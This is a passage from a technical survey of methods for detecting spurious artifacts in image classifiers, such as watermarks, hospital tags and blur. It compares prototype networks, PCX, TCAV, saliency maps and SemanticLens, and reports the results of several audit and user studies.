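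A convolutional network first turns the image $\mathbf{x}$ into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers $\mathbf{f}^{(h,w)}(\mathbf{x})$ at each position. Each learned prototype $i$ is a list $\mathbf{r}_i$ of the same length. With $d^2=\lVert\mathbf{f}^{(h,w)}(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{r}_i\rVert^2$ as the squared distance between the two, their similarity is

$$s_i^{(h,w)}(\mathbf{x})=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

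where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 0.69 for a squared distance of 1 and 0.10 for a squared distance of 10. ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity for each learned prototype, wherever in the image it occurs, and adds up these values with learned weights to get the class scores.

Training adjusts the convolutional layers, the learned prototypes and the weights together. Afterwards, ProtoPNet replaces each $\mathbf{r}_i$ with the nearest list from a real training image. This can lower accuracy slightly, but every learned prototype then corresponds to a place in a training image. To explain a prediction, ProtoPNet shows parts of the new image next to the learned prototypes they resemble. A related model, ProtoTree, uses the similarities to choose a path through a decision tree.

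A network with this design can still learn artifacts. If a watermark helps it recognise cartons, a learned prototype can represent the watermark. In principle, an auditor could find the watermark by looking through the learned prototypes, without computing relevances or clusters, but the original visualisation makes it difficult to see what each prototype represents.

### Where a learned prototype appears to look

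ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and cuts out the patch with the highest values. This assumes that each position in the grid describes the part of the image directly beneath it. In a deep network, a position can depend on a much larger area, sometimes the entire image. The patch may therefore miss the pixels that produced the similarity.

In *This looks More Like that* (2022), Srishti Gautam and colleagues examined ProtoPNet with a range of artifacts and criticised its explanations as coarse and imprecise. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues' summary of the findings, this imprecision can hide a model's reliance on an artifact such as a watermark. Gautam and colleagues proposed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which extends LRP with a rule for the layer that computes the similarities. PRP produces a heatmap by passing the similarity to one learned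 prototype back through the whole network to the pixels. They also clustered these heatmaps to separate images with artifacts from clean ones, a method similar to SpRAy.

Xu-Darme and colleagues then checked how well the visualisations identify the pixels that most affect the similarity. They deleted up to 2% of an image, starting with the pixels that a visualisation ranked highest, and measured how much of the similarity remained. The table gives their scores for ProtoTree on the CUB-200 bird photographs. Lower scores are better, and 200 means that the deletion had no effect. SmoothGrad, another saliency method, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

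| Visualisation | Learned prototypes | Matching parts of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged grid (original method) | 196 | 190 |
| SmoothGrad | 181 | 164 |
| PRP | 153 | 130 |

Deleting the pixels that ProtoTree's own visualisation highlights barely changed the similarity. ProtoPNet's original visualisation method was also worse than PRP, but the gap was smaller on photographs cropped around the bird, where even a random patch is likely to land on the bird.

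An imprecise visualisation can also make a sound model look biased. The researchers used outlines of the birds to find highlighted patches that lay almost entirely on the background, with less than 5% of their pixels on the bird. With ProtoTree's original visualisation, this was true of 35.4% of the learned prototypes and 51.9% of the matching parts in test images. An auditor might conclude that the model recognises birds by the branches they sit on. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, leaving only one such learned prototype.

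However, a patch can pass the 5% threshold with most of its pixels on the background, so the low figure does not mean that ProtoTree ignores branches. When ProtoPNet used VGG19 as its convolutional part, 10% of its learned prototypes still lay on the background according to PRP, compared with 1.3% when it used ResNet50. Some of the apparent reliance on the background may therefore be real, and it seems to depend on which convolutional network ProtoPNet uses.

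Even a correct heatmap may not show whether the network matched colour, shape or texture, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found some matches unintelligible. They conclude that such networks are not really explainable by design.

### A part of the network or a description of it

The word "prototype" means different things in ProtoPNet and PCX. Dreyer and colleagues describe PCX prototypes as prediction strategies and ProtoPNet prototypes as image parts. A prototype that ProtoPNet learns for "carton" might be the corner of a box or a few characters of a watermark, while a PCX prototype is a combination, such as a lot of watermark with a little cardboard.

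The two kinds of prototype also have different roles in the prediction. ProtoPNet computes each class score as a weighted sum of similarities to its learned prototypes. If a prototype has a similarity of 5 and a weight of 1.2 for "carton", removing it lowers that score by exactly 6. With PCX, the auditor can delete a prototype or fit twice as many without changing any prediction. This makes PCX safe to apply to a model in use, but it also means that a PCX prototype can be a poor summary of what the model does.

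The guarantee in ProtoPNet covers only the last step and does not explain why the convolutional layers produce similar features for two parts. As with single neurons, removing a learned prototype is not the same as removing the watermark from the picture.

An auditor often receives a finished model and has to decide whether it is safe to use. Converting it into a ProtoPNet requires retraining, which takes labelled images and computing time and may reduce accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja note that networks with built-in explanations often perform worse than ordinary ones. PCX also needs images of each class, but it does not change the model's weights.

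The more serious problem is that retraining produces a different model. ProtoPNet normally adjusts the convolutional layers along with the learned prototypes, so the new network may rely on different features from the original. For example, only one of the two classifiers trained on the same horse photographs relied on the copyright tag. If the retrained network has a learned prototype for a watermark, the data contain an artifact that a model can exploit, but the auditor still has to test whether the original model relies on it. The original may also rely on the watermark even if the retrained network has no such prototype.

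## Common, rare and diffuse artifacts

The methods differ in how well they cope with common, rare and diffuse artifacts, and with artifacts that the auditor's images do not contain.

### One prototype at different frequencies

The effect of frequency is easiest to see with an invented class that PCX describes with one prototype. Consider only the entry for a watermark concept. Its relevance is 0.6 in images with the watermark and 0 in the others, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a fraction $p$ of the images have the watermark, the prototype's entry is the mean, $0.6p$. The noise contributes 0.01 to the variance, and the mixture of two kinds of image contributes $0.36p(1-p)$. An average image with the watermark therefore lies

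$$z(p)=\frac{0.6\,(1-p)}{\sqrt{0.01+0.36\,p(1-p)}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. For an image without it, $0.6p$ replaces the numerator, and the distance is below the mean.

| Share of images with the watermark | Prototype's entry | Distance of an image with it | Distance of an image without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
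| 95% | 0.57 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

When 2% of the images carry the watermark, the prototype shows no sign of it and the affected images are clear outliers. At 95%, the affected images look ordinary, and the auditor can find the watermark only by examining the prototype. The outliers are then the images without a watermark, so an automatic alarm would flag the few predictions that did not use one. A careful auditor could still learn from these flags, because the flagged predictions would all underuse the same concept.

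A detection threshold of three standard deviations misses the watermark once more than about 7% of the class has it, because the affected images widen the distribution and so look less unusual. Increasing the watermark's relevance would hardly help. Even without any noise, the affected images are only $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean, where $p$ is the fraction of the class with the watermark, and this distance falls to 3 at $p=0.1$. The same limit applies to the centre of the affected group when the Gaussian covers many concepts.

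For the band-aids, which appear in 46% of the benign images, the limit is 1.1 standard deviations. The medical audits by Pahde and colleagues fit this pattern. The noisy electrocardiograms made up half of their class and did not look like outliers. But when the researchers planted timestamps or extra brightness in 10% of a class, SpRAy on latent relevances showed clear outlier clusters in a ResNet50 and a VGG16. The comparison is loose because SpRAy identifies separate groups rather than measuring distances from a single Gaussian.

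When 50% of the images contain the artifact, a single prototype describes neither the images with it nor those without it. The prototype's entry of 0.30 is three noise standard deviations from both groups, so hardly any real image resembles it. Using two components solves this, with one centred near 0 and the other near 0.6.

### Why a small group may not get a prototype

A second component may not help if the watermark is rare. PCX starts from k-means, which reduces the squared distances between images and their cluster centres. Separating a fraction $p$ of the images that lies at a distance $d$ from the rest lowers the average squared distance by $p(1-p)d^2$. For a watermark in 2% of the images and $d = 0.6$, this is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.36 ≈ 0.007.

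Now suppose that half the cartons are brown and half are white, and that the colour changes another entry by only 0.2. Separating the two colours lowers the average by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.01. The second prototype will therefore tend to separate the cartons by colour, although the watermark has three times the effect on the images that contain it. In a class of 1,300 images, the 26 with a watermark would be divided between the brown and white prototypes and would barely change either.

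Using more prototypes can help, as it did with the cats in cartons. The auditor should also look at the least likely images assigned to each prototype, because the images closest to a prototype are by construction the least likely to show a rare artifact.

An artifact's frequency does not explain every miss. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps and brightness changes to the same share of a class, yet in the Vision Transformers only the brightness change got a prototype. The layer they examined in the endoscopy model did encode the timestamp. A single neuron's activation ranked images with a timestamp above those without one with an AUC of 0.95, and a CAV reached 0.99. The audit therefore lost the timestamp when it converted the activations into relevances and grouped them.

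Averages over a class can hide rare artifacts in other methods too. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) propose a table that lists how much saliency each named part of the image receives. A separate model outlines parts such as a mane, hooves or a watermark. The method averages the saliency inside each outline, then averages these values over the images. Because it matches parts by name, it treats watermarks in different corners as the same part.

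The second average can run over all images or only over those in which the model found the part. This choice determines how high a rare artifact ranks. In one controlled test, the watermark had an average saliency of 0.0135 where it occurred, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. If only 2% of the images had a watermark and the average ran over all images, the watermark's value would drop to 0.0003, and it would rank below hooves that appear in every image. Averaging only over the images that contain a part avoids this, but somebody usually has to put "watermark" on the list of parts. For three ImageNet classes, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve typical parts and edited its suggestions. Such a list is unlikely to include an artifact nobody expects.

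### Typical and valid predictions

A high likelihood in PCX means that a prediction is typical of the class, whether or not the model had a valid reason for it. Predictions that rely on band-aids, blur or watermarks are typical if the model relied on them throughout training.

Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual explanation may reflect clinically valid behaviour that the model rarely uses, rather than an artifact. A doctor who discarded every outlier could lose correct diagnoses of rare forms of a disease.

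Some prototypes are hard to classify as artifacts or valid features. For the ImageNet class "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, Dreyer and colleagues found a prototype that shows the whole tree and no fruit. A tree is good evidence that buckeyes are nearby, but it is not the object the label names. They suggest either removing these images from the training data, or keeping them and attaching a warning to new predictions that match the prototype. The auditor has to choose based on her knowledge of the task, because the likelihood is the same whichever option she prefers.

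An auditor who only compares prototypes can miss an artifact that they share, as with the pacemaker neuron. In "pickelhaube", a concept for grey had high relevance in three of the eight prototypes, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise black-and-white photographs. Someone who compared only these three would see group pictures, uniforms and helmets, and might overlook that all of them are old photographs. It makes sense to read the largest entries of every prototype, including the shared ones.

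Comparing the model with a second one can also help. Hinns and Martens used a dataset of actions in which nearly all training images of an action share a kind of setting, such as rock walls for climbing and water for diving. They trained one network on these images and another on a mixture that included other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person had higher saliency in the second network, and rock and water were generally less important. Even so, the person was the most influential part in only one of the six combinations of network and action. The second network's training images still included many with the usual setting, so it may also have relied on the setting.

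### Blur, colour and brightness

A diffuse artifact, such as the tissue colours of the two hospitals, changes all or much of the image. It affects the same pixels as the object, so a saliency map cannot separate the artifact from the object.

A saliency map can even draw attention away from an artifact. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants suggested which features mattered to a classifier. Those who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often, and colour and background less often, than those who did not. The study recommends showing global measures, such as overall brightness and contrast, next to the map.

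Tests of saliency maps may not reveal this weakness, because they need a correct region to compare the map with, and a colour cast over the entire picture has no such region. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) planted blur only at the edges of the picture, dimming only in the centre and a change of hue only in a vertical stripe.

PCX can do better here if brightness changes the relevance of several channels in the same way. The brightened images then move together in the concept space and can get their own prototype, as the brightened X-rays did.

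How many neurons share the artifact depends on the layer. Pahde and colleagues measured how well the best single neuron in each of several VGG16 layers separated brightened X-rays from the others. The AUC was 0.56 in the fourth convolutional layer, 0.68 in the seventh, 0.82 in the tenth and 0.97 in the last. A CAV, which combines all the neurons in a layer, reached 1.0 in all four, so the lower layers also encoded the artifact, but across several neurons. To find this kind of artifact, an auditor should therefore inspect single neurons in high layers or use directions such as CAVs.

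The researchers also found signs that a ResNet50 trained on the unaltered skin-lesion images uses colour. One PCX prototype for ordinary moles relied on red skin. For melanoma, a group of neurons with similar relevance patterns responded to a bluish tint. Red skin may come from the patient, the light or the camera, so the auditor still has to check whether it is an artifact. The researchers did not report how changing the colours affects the predictions.

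Networks with learned prototypes have more difficulty with diffuse artifacts. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, planted one by saving the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species in CUB-200 as strongly compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. They trained three ProtoPNets on the resulting dataset, then replaced compressed test images that the networks had classified correctly with the uncompressed originals. Similarity to the best-matching learned prototype dropped sharply and accuracy also fell, which shows that the networks had relied on the compression.

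ProtoPNet's explanation did not show that compression was the reason for the match. A person who sees two wings side by side will assume that the network compared wings. In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint to see, which made the networks match a learned prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, although the predicted species stayed correct. The networks can therefore match image regions that do not look similar to a person.

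### Overlap and entanglement

An artifact overlaps a valid feature if both lie on the same pixels, as when hair crosses a lesion. It is entangled with a valid feature if the network represents both with the same neurons or directions. In Pahde and colleagues' example, the neurons that respond to colour patterns indicating a type of lesion may also respond to natural differences in skin tone.

Overlap defeats saliency maps, but PCX can separate the two features if they use different channels, as with the watermark across the cartons.

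Entanglement is harder for PCX. Suppose a channel for red has a relevance of 0.2 in two images, in one because the lesion is red and in the other because the surrounding skin is red. These values don't distinguish the two cases, but a concept heatmap can, since the relevance lies on the lesion in the first image and around it in the second. If the lesion and the skin tone also overlap, neither the channel nor the position distinguishes them, and the auditor has to change the colour in the image and see whether the prediction changes.

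Attempts to remove an artifact from a network give some idea of how common entanglement is. Pahde and colleagues tried a method that subtracts the artifact's direction from the activations of every image. Accuracy on images without a planted circle fell from 0.85 to 0.42 for the VGG16 trained with black circles around melanomas, but only from 0.87 to 0.82 for the ResNet50. The VGG16 evidently used something in that direction to classify ordinary lesions as well. The network may entangle the circle with valid features, or the CAV may have pointed in a slightly wrong direction, so that subtracting it also removed valid features.

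Artifacts that vary in position pose a milder problem, particularly for clustering saliency maps. When Pahde and colleagues grouped images by latent relevance in the skin-lesion ResNet50, those with rulers formed a cluster. When they grouped the same images by heatmap, those with rulers were scattered throughout. Images with the black circle, which is always around the edge, formed a cluster both times.

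### Artifacts missing from the audit images

An auditor may not have the training images, perhaps because a hospital cannot share them. If her own images contain no rulers, a neuron that detects rulers will have no relevance in any prediction she examines, so no prototype, cluster or extracted concept can represent rulers, however strongly a ruler would affect the model's output. The same happens if she has the original photographs but not the altered versions used in training, such as the aeroplane images with blue padding.

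Saliency maps may sometimes hint at an artifact. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small test in which every training image of an automobile has a 5 × 5 pixel white marker in the top left corner and no image of a cat does. On test images without the marker, the Grad-CAM heatmap still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and a plain saliency map did so 56% of the time. One possible reason is that a missing marker is evidence that the image does not show an automobile.

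This is a favourable case because the marker was always in the same place. An auditor who sees a highlighted empty corner can tell that something is wrong, but not that the model is responding to the absence of a white square. A colour cast, or a watermark that changes position, would not show up this way.

Pahde and colleagues describe another option, a method called DORA, which can use the network to generate an artificial image that strongly activates each neuron. It then compares the neurons by how they respond to each other's images and looks for unusual neurons. On the skin-lesion network, it singled out neurons for rulers and white hair. Those artifacts were in the data, so this result does not show that an auditor would recognise a ruler from generated images alone.

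Someone who can name an artifact, such as a ruler, can define a concept activation vector (CAV) for it with images from elsewhere. TCAV can then compute derivatives along that vector on images without a ruler. But if a later neuron becomes active only when a ruler is clearly present, its gradient is zero on images without one, and the test can miss the artifact.

A CAV for a planted artifact can also help find similar artifacts that occur naturally in the data. Pahde and colleagues used CAVs for the timestamp and the black circle to rank endoscopy and skin images without planted artifacts. The images near the top contained similar real artifacts.

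### Blind spots by method

The table rates how well each family of methods exposes an artifact to an auditor who looks at the methods' output. "E" means at least one study observed the result, sometimes in a single network. "R" means the rating is inferred from how the method works. The ratings for named concepts assume the auditor already suspects the artifact.

Most ratings for factorisation are based on reasoning, because studies of these methods rarely planted artifacts. An artifact in 2% of the images contributes little to the reconstruction error, so a factorisation with few concepts can leave it out. The rating for common artifacts is mixed because PCA can miss an artifact that every image shares, while NMF should keep it.

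| Artifact | Single saliency maps | SpRAy | PCX | Tests for a named concept | Factorisation | Learned prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In half the class or more | Good (E) | Mixed (E) | Good (E) | Mixed: needs images of the class without it (R) | Mixed (R) | Good (R) |
| In 10% of the class or less | Weak: too many maps to inspect (R) | Mixed (E) | Mixed (E) | Good, given enough examples (R) | Weak (R) | Weak (R) |
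| Changes position | Good (R) | Weak on heatmaps, good on latent relevances (E) | Good (E) | Good (E) | Good (R) | Good (R) |
| Diffuse | Weak (E) | Mixed (E) | Good (E) | Good (E) | Mixed (R) | Weak (E) |
| Overlaps a valid feature | Weak (R) | Weak on heatmaps, better on latent relevances (R) | Good if the channels differ (E) | Good (E) | Mixed (R) | Weak (R) |
| Entangled with a valid feature | Weak (R) | Weak (R) | Weak (R) | Weak (E) | Mixed: may separate the meanings of a neuron (R) | Weak (R) |
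| Missing from the audit images | Mixed: only with a fixed position (E) | Weak (R) | Weak (R) | Mixed: needs outside examples (R) | Weak (R) | Mixed: needs the stored training patches (R) |

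## Finding an artifact that nobody has named

Researchers have used saliency maps, clusters and prototypes to find artifacts they did not expect, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. But most of these researchers had helped develop the methods and were looking for faults, so their successes do not show how often other auditors would notice an artifact they had not been warned about.

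### Planted artifacts and unwarned users

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks whose faults they knew. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

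They planted three artifacts: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each artifact appeared in images of a single class. The networks estimated the developmental stage of a hand from an X-ray, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog.

To confirm that a network relied on an artifact, the researchers computed what they call a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class for an image $x$, let $x_c$ be the same image with artifact $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that goes with the artifact. The score is

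$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}=P\big(f(x_c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big).$$

If a network assigns 200 clean X-rays to other classes, and adding a tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network reliant if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. Most of the networks in the medical audits by Pahde and colleagues would score below 0.85. The reliant networks in this study therefore depended on their artifacts more strongly than usual, which should have made the fault easier to find.

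The researchers tested four saliency methods, TCAV, and influence functions. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's loss on a given image.

For the saliency maps, they measured how similar two maps look with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

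- Known artifact: the reliant network's map for an image with the artifact, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. A high value is good.
- Unknown artifact: the reliant network's map for a clean image, compared with the normal network's map for a clean image. A high value is bad, because the auditor sees nothing unusual.
- False alarm: the normal network's map for an image with the artifact, compared with the reliant network's map. A high value is bad, because the two networks look alike although only one relies on the artifact.

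The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Artifact | Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Known artifact | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag | Unknown artifact | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur | Known artifact | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur | Unknown artifact | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
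| Blur | False alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well, so they can help an auditor who already suspects it, but none highlighted the blur. The maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Across the three tasks, the normal networks' maps for tagged images had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 with the ideal map for a reliant network.

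The values for unknown artifacts are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which on the researchers' scale means that the two networks' maps looked quite different. But two normal networks with different random starting weights may also produce different maps, and an auditor can't use a difference to find a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of clean images do not reveal the artifact.

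TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not reliance on the blur. For the hands, they also tested the regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. The scores for these valid concepts did not differ detectably between reliant and normal networks, so an auditor who tested only those concepts would have had no warning. TCAV did not, however, raise false alarms about the normal networks.

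When the network relied on the tag, influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top, but the auditor had to start from a tagged image to see this. If she had no reason to choose one, she would miss it.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible artifacts and gave the other group no warning. The table shows the median ratings.

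| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, reliant model | Warned, normal model | Warned, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the reliant model, and that only TCAV did so for participants with a warning. However, the medians suggest that SmoothGrad maps and TCAV scores made unwarned participants a little more doubtful, though a rating of 3 would hardly keep a faulty model out of use. Unwarned participants who saw either explanation rated the reliant model one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median ratings of both models by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same.

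The study appeared the year before PCX and did not test any prototype or clustering method. The researchers did check ACE's segmentation step, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Traces that people cannot see

In a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a network that relies on the artifact. If the classifier does better than guessing on networks it has never seen, the explanations contain information about that reliance, whether or not a person could notice it.

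The researchers used simple images of flat shapes (the dSprites dataset) and computer-generated three-dimensional objects (3dshapes). They planted a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each artifact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

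The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from reliant networks, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{reliant}},P_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $P_{\text{reliant}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If they are identical, the classifier can only guess, and its loss is one bit. In practice, the classifiers were too far from this optimum for their loss to be a good estimate, so the researchers used accuracy as the score.

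The table gives the accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 50.

| Images | Planted artifact | Saliency maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

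All the explanations contained some information about the artifact. On 3dshapes, saliency maps were at least 98% accurate at identifying networks that relied on the artifact, even when the image belonged to another class and did not contain it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that a person could have used to identify these networks.

They also found a weakness in the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a test on artificial saliency maps, perfect maps scored 1.000 on the measure for known artifacts, and pure noise scored 0.965. Their own classifier was right 82% of the time with the perfect maps and 51% with the noise. This casts doubt on the similarity scores in the earlier study but does not affect its user study.

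The two papers can be reconciled, because explanations can contain information about an artifact that people fail to find. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on the same artifact, so it could learn the typical signs of that artifact without anyone naming it. An auditor has one network and no labelled examples to compare it with. She could train a similar collection of networks herself, but she would have to choose an artifact to plant, so she would no longer be searching for an unknown one.

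Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) also reached a more favourable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They planted artifacts in chest X-rays and tested whether explanations could expose them. SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier with built-in explanations, did best, and the researchers consider both reliable for identifying faulty behaviour. But someone who plants an artifact knows what a good explanation should highlight, so the result supports using these methods to check a suspicion. It does not contradict the finding that people overlook artifacts they have not been warned about.

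### What prototypes change

Adebayo and colleagues' comparison for unknown artifacts assumes that the auditor looks only at clean images. Prototypes largely remove this obstacle if the artifact is common, because PCX analyses all the training predictions of a class and so includes the affected images without the auditor having to choose them. In one of Adebayo and colleagues' examples, every pre-puberty X-ray carries a hospital tag, so the images next to every prototype would show a tag.

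The auditor must still recognise the tag as an artifact. Hospital tags are a normal part of X-rays, so six tagged X-rays side by side may look ordinary to her. Comparing the prototypes would not help, because they would all share the tag. A concept heatmap could draw her attention to it, but the saliency maps in the study often highlighted the tag even in networks that did not use it. The researchers did not test LRP, which PCX uses, so LRP's false alarm rate could be higher or lower.

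Prototypes may be more helpful for finding blur, which all the saliency methods and TCAV failed to reveal. An auditor who sees several blurry pictures together can notice what they have in common without a heatmap to outline it, as the developers of PCX did with the Windsor ties. However, they knew the method well and were examining an error when they found the blur.

Some of the benefit may come simply from looking at training images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which saliency maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. PCX also shows training images, along with the concepts behind each group. A fair user study of PCX would therefore need a control group that sees ordinary images of the class, without prototypes or concepts, to test whether the grouping helps people find the tag.

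Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Cardozo and colleagues tested prototypes, so their results cannot rank PCX against the other methods. The five gastroenterologists in the study by Storås and colleagues saw prototypes, but their task was to match them to medical findings. CRAFT's user study gives some reason for optimism about concepts in general. People who saw its concepts were much better at predicting the answers of the biased husky-and-wolf classifier, which would be difficult without noticing the bias in some form. But predicting a model's answers differs from judging whether the model uses valid evidence.

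Expert knowledge may matter as much as the type of explanation. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) presents DiffChest, which explains a diagnosis with synthetic chest X-rays. A radiologist with twelve years of experience checked these images for confounders, such as a catheter that a model might mistake for a sign of pneumonia. Three radiologists then annotated real X-rays and found that the same confounders were common there too. This suggests that specialists can recognise artifacts in explanations when they are looking for them, but it does not show what they would notice without being told to look.

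### Matching neurons to descriptions

Several newer methods name concepts automatically, which would spare the auditor from interpreting hundreds of neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) uses models such as CLIP, which represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space, where a photograph of a palm tree lies close to the words "palm tree".

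For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their CLIP vectors. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images were enough for a stable average. The auditor can then search for neurons by typing a word such as "watermark". She can also write a list of artifacts she suspects and compute how well each neuron matches it:

$$a_k^{\text{spur}}=\max_{v\in V_{\text{spur}}}\big[s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(\vartheta_0,\vartheta_k)\big].$$

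$V_{\text{spur}}$ contains the vectors of the suspected artifacts, $\vartheta_k$ is the neuron's average vector, $\vartheta_0$ is the vector of an empty text, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. A positive score means the neuron fits one of the suspected artifacts better than it fits the empty text. The auditor computes a second score in the same way from a list of valid concepts. CRP then shows how relevant each neuron is to the class.

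The researchers audited the class "ox" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Their valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some relevant neurons matched none of the concepts on the initial list, so the researchers looked at those neurons' images and found an Indian person, a palm tree and a watermark. All three occur together with oxen in the training data, for example in pictures of farmers ploughing a field.

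The paper describes SemanticLens as working without human input, but here people wrote the lists of concepts and interpreted the neurons that the lists did not cover. These unmatched neurons matter most in a search for unknown artifacts. SemanticLens leaves the auditor fewer neurons to inspect, but she still has to recognise what they respond to. The method also depends on the model that supplies the descriptions. If CLIP does not represent a slight difference between two scanners, no text query will find the neuron that responds to it.

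To check whether the suspected artifacts affected predictions, the researchers generated pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, without an ox. They measured how well the score for "ox" separated these pictures from real photographs of oxen. The AUC was above 0.98 for each artifact alone, so pictures with only one artifact rarely scored as high as real photographs of oxen. With all three in one picture, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the five highest-scoring classes for more than half of the pictures. The combination clearly raised the score, although other things in the generated pictures may have contributed.

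The researchers audited 26 further classes and found relevant artifacts or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". They did not compare these findings with a set of known answers, so the audit does not show how many artifacts SemanticLens missed.

### Descriptions learned without labels

The auditor has to give SemanticLens the words to search for. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) let a vision-language model write the descriptions instead. The model takes an image and produces text, and they trained it on photographs of plants and animals without class labels or concept annotations.

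The model writes several descriptions $c$ of an image $x$, and CLIP scores how well each one distinguishes the image from the others in a batch $B$:

$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{\exp(t_c^\top v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'\in B}\exp(t_c^\top v_{x'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are the CLIP vectors of the description and the image, and $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity affect the score. In the batch of 1,300 images, a description that fits every image equally well scores $-\ln 1300\approx-7.2$, while one that fits only its own image scores close to 0. Over ten rounds, the researchers trained the model to prefer high-scoring descriptions to low-scoring ones.

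Xiang and colleagues applied the trained model to 29,967 skin-lesion images from ISIC. Without a list of artifacts, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture", which describe the band-aids beside benign lesions. But it did not identify the markers as artifacts. The researchers chose which groups of concepts to filter out using labels that show which images contain a patch. An auditor without these labels would have to pick out the suspicious phrases from a long list of descriptions, mostly of lesions and skin.

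The researchers also used the labels to check the filter. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% contained a patch, and it flagged 83.4% of all the images with one. They removed the flagged images from the training data and retrained a simple classifier that uses each image's similarity to the concepts. Then they pasted patches into malignant images that the classifier had recognised correctly. It misclassified 74.9% of these patched images before the filtering and 59.9% after.

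The patches therefore still changed most of the predictions. The classifier may have learned the correlation from the images that the filter missed, but the pasted patches may also have disrupted its predictions in other ways, as pasted band-aids did with Nauta and colleagues' second classifier.

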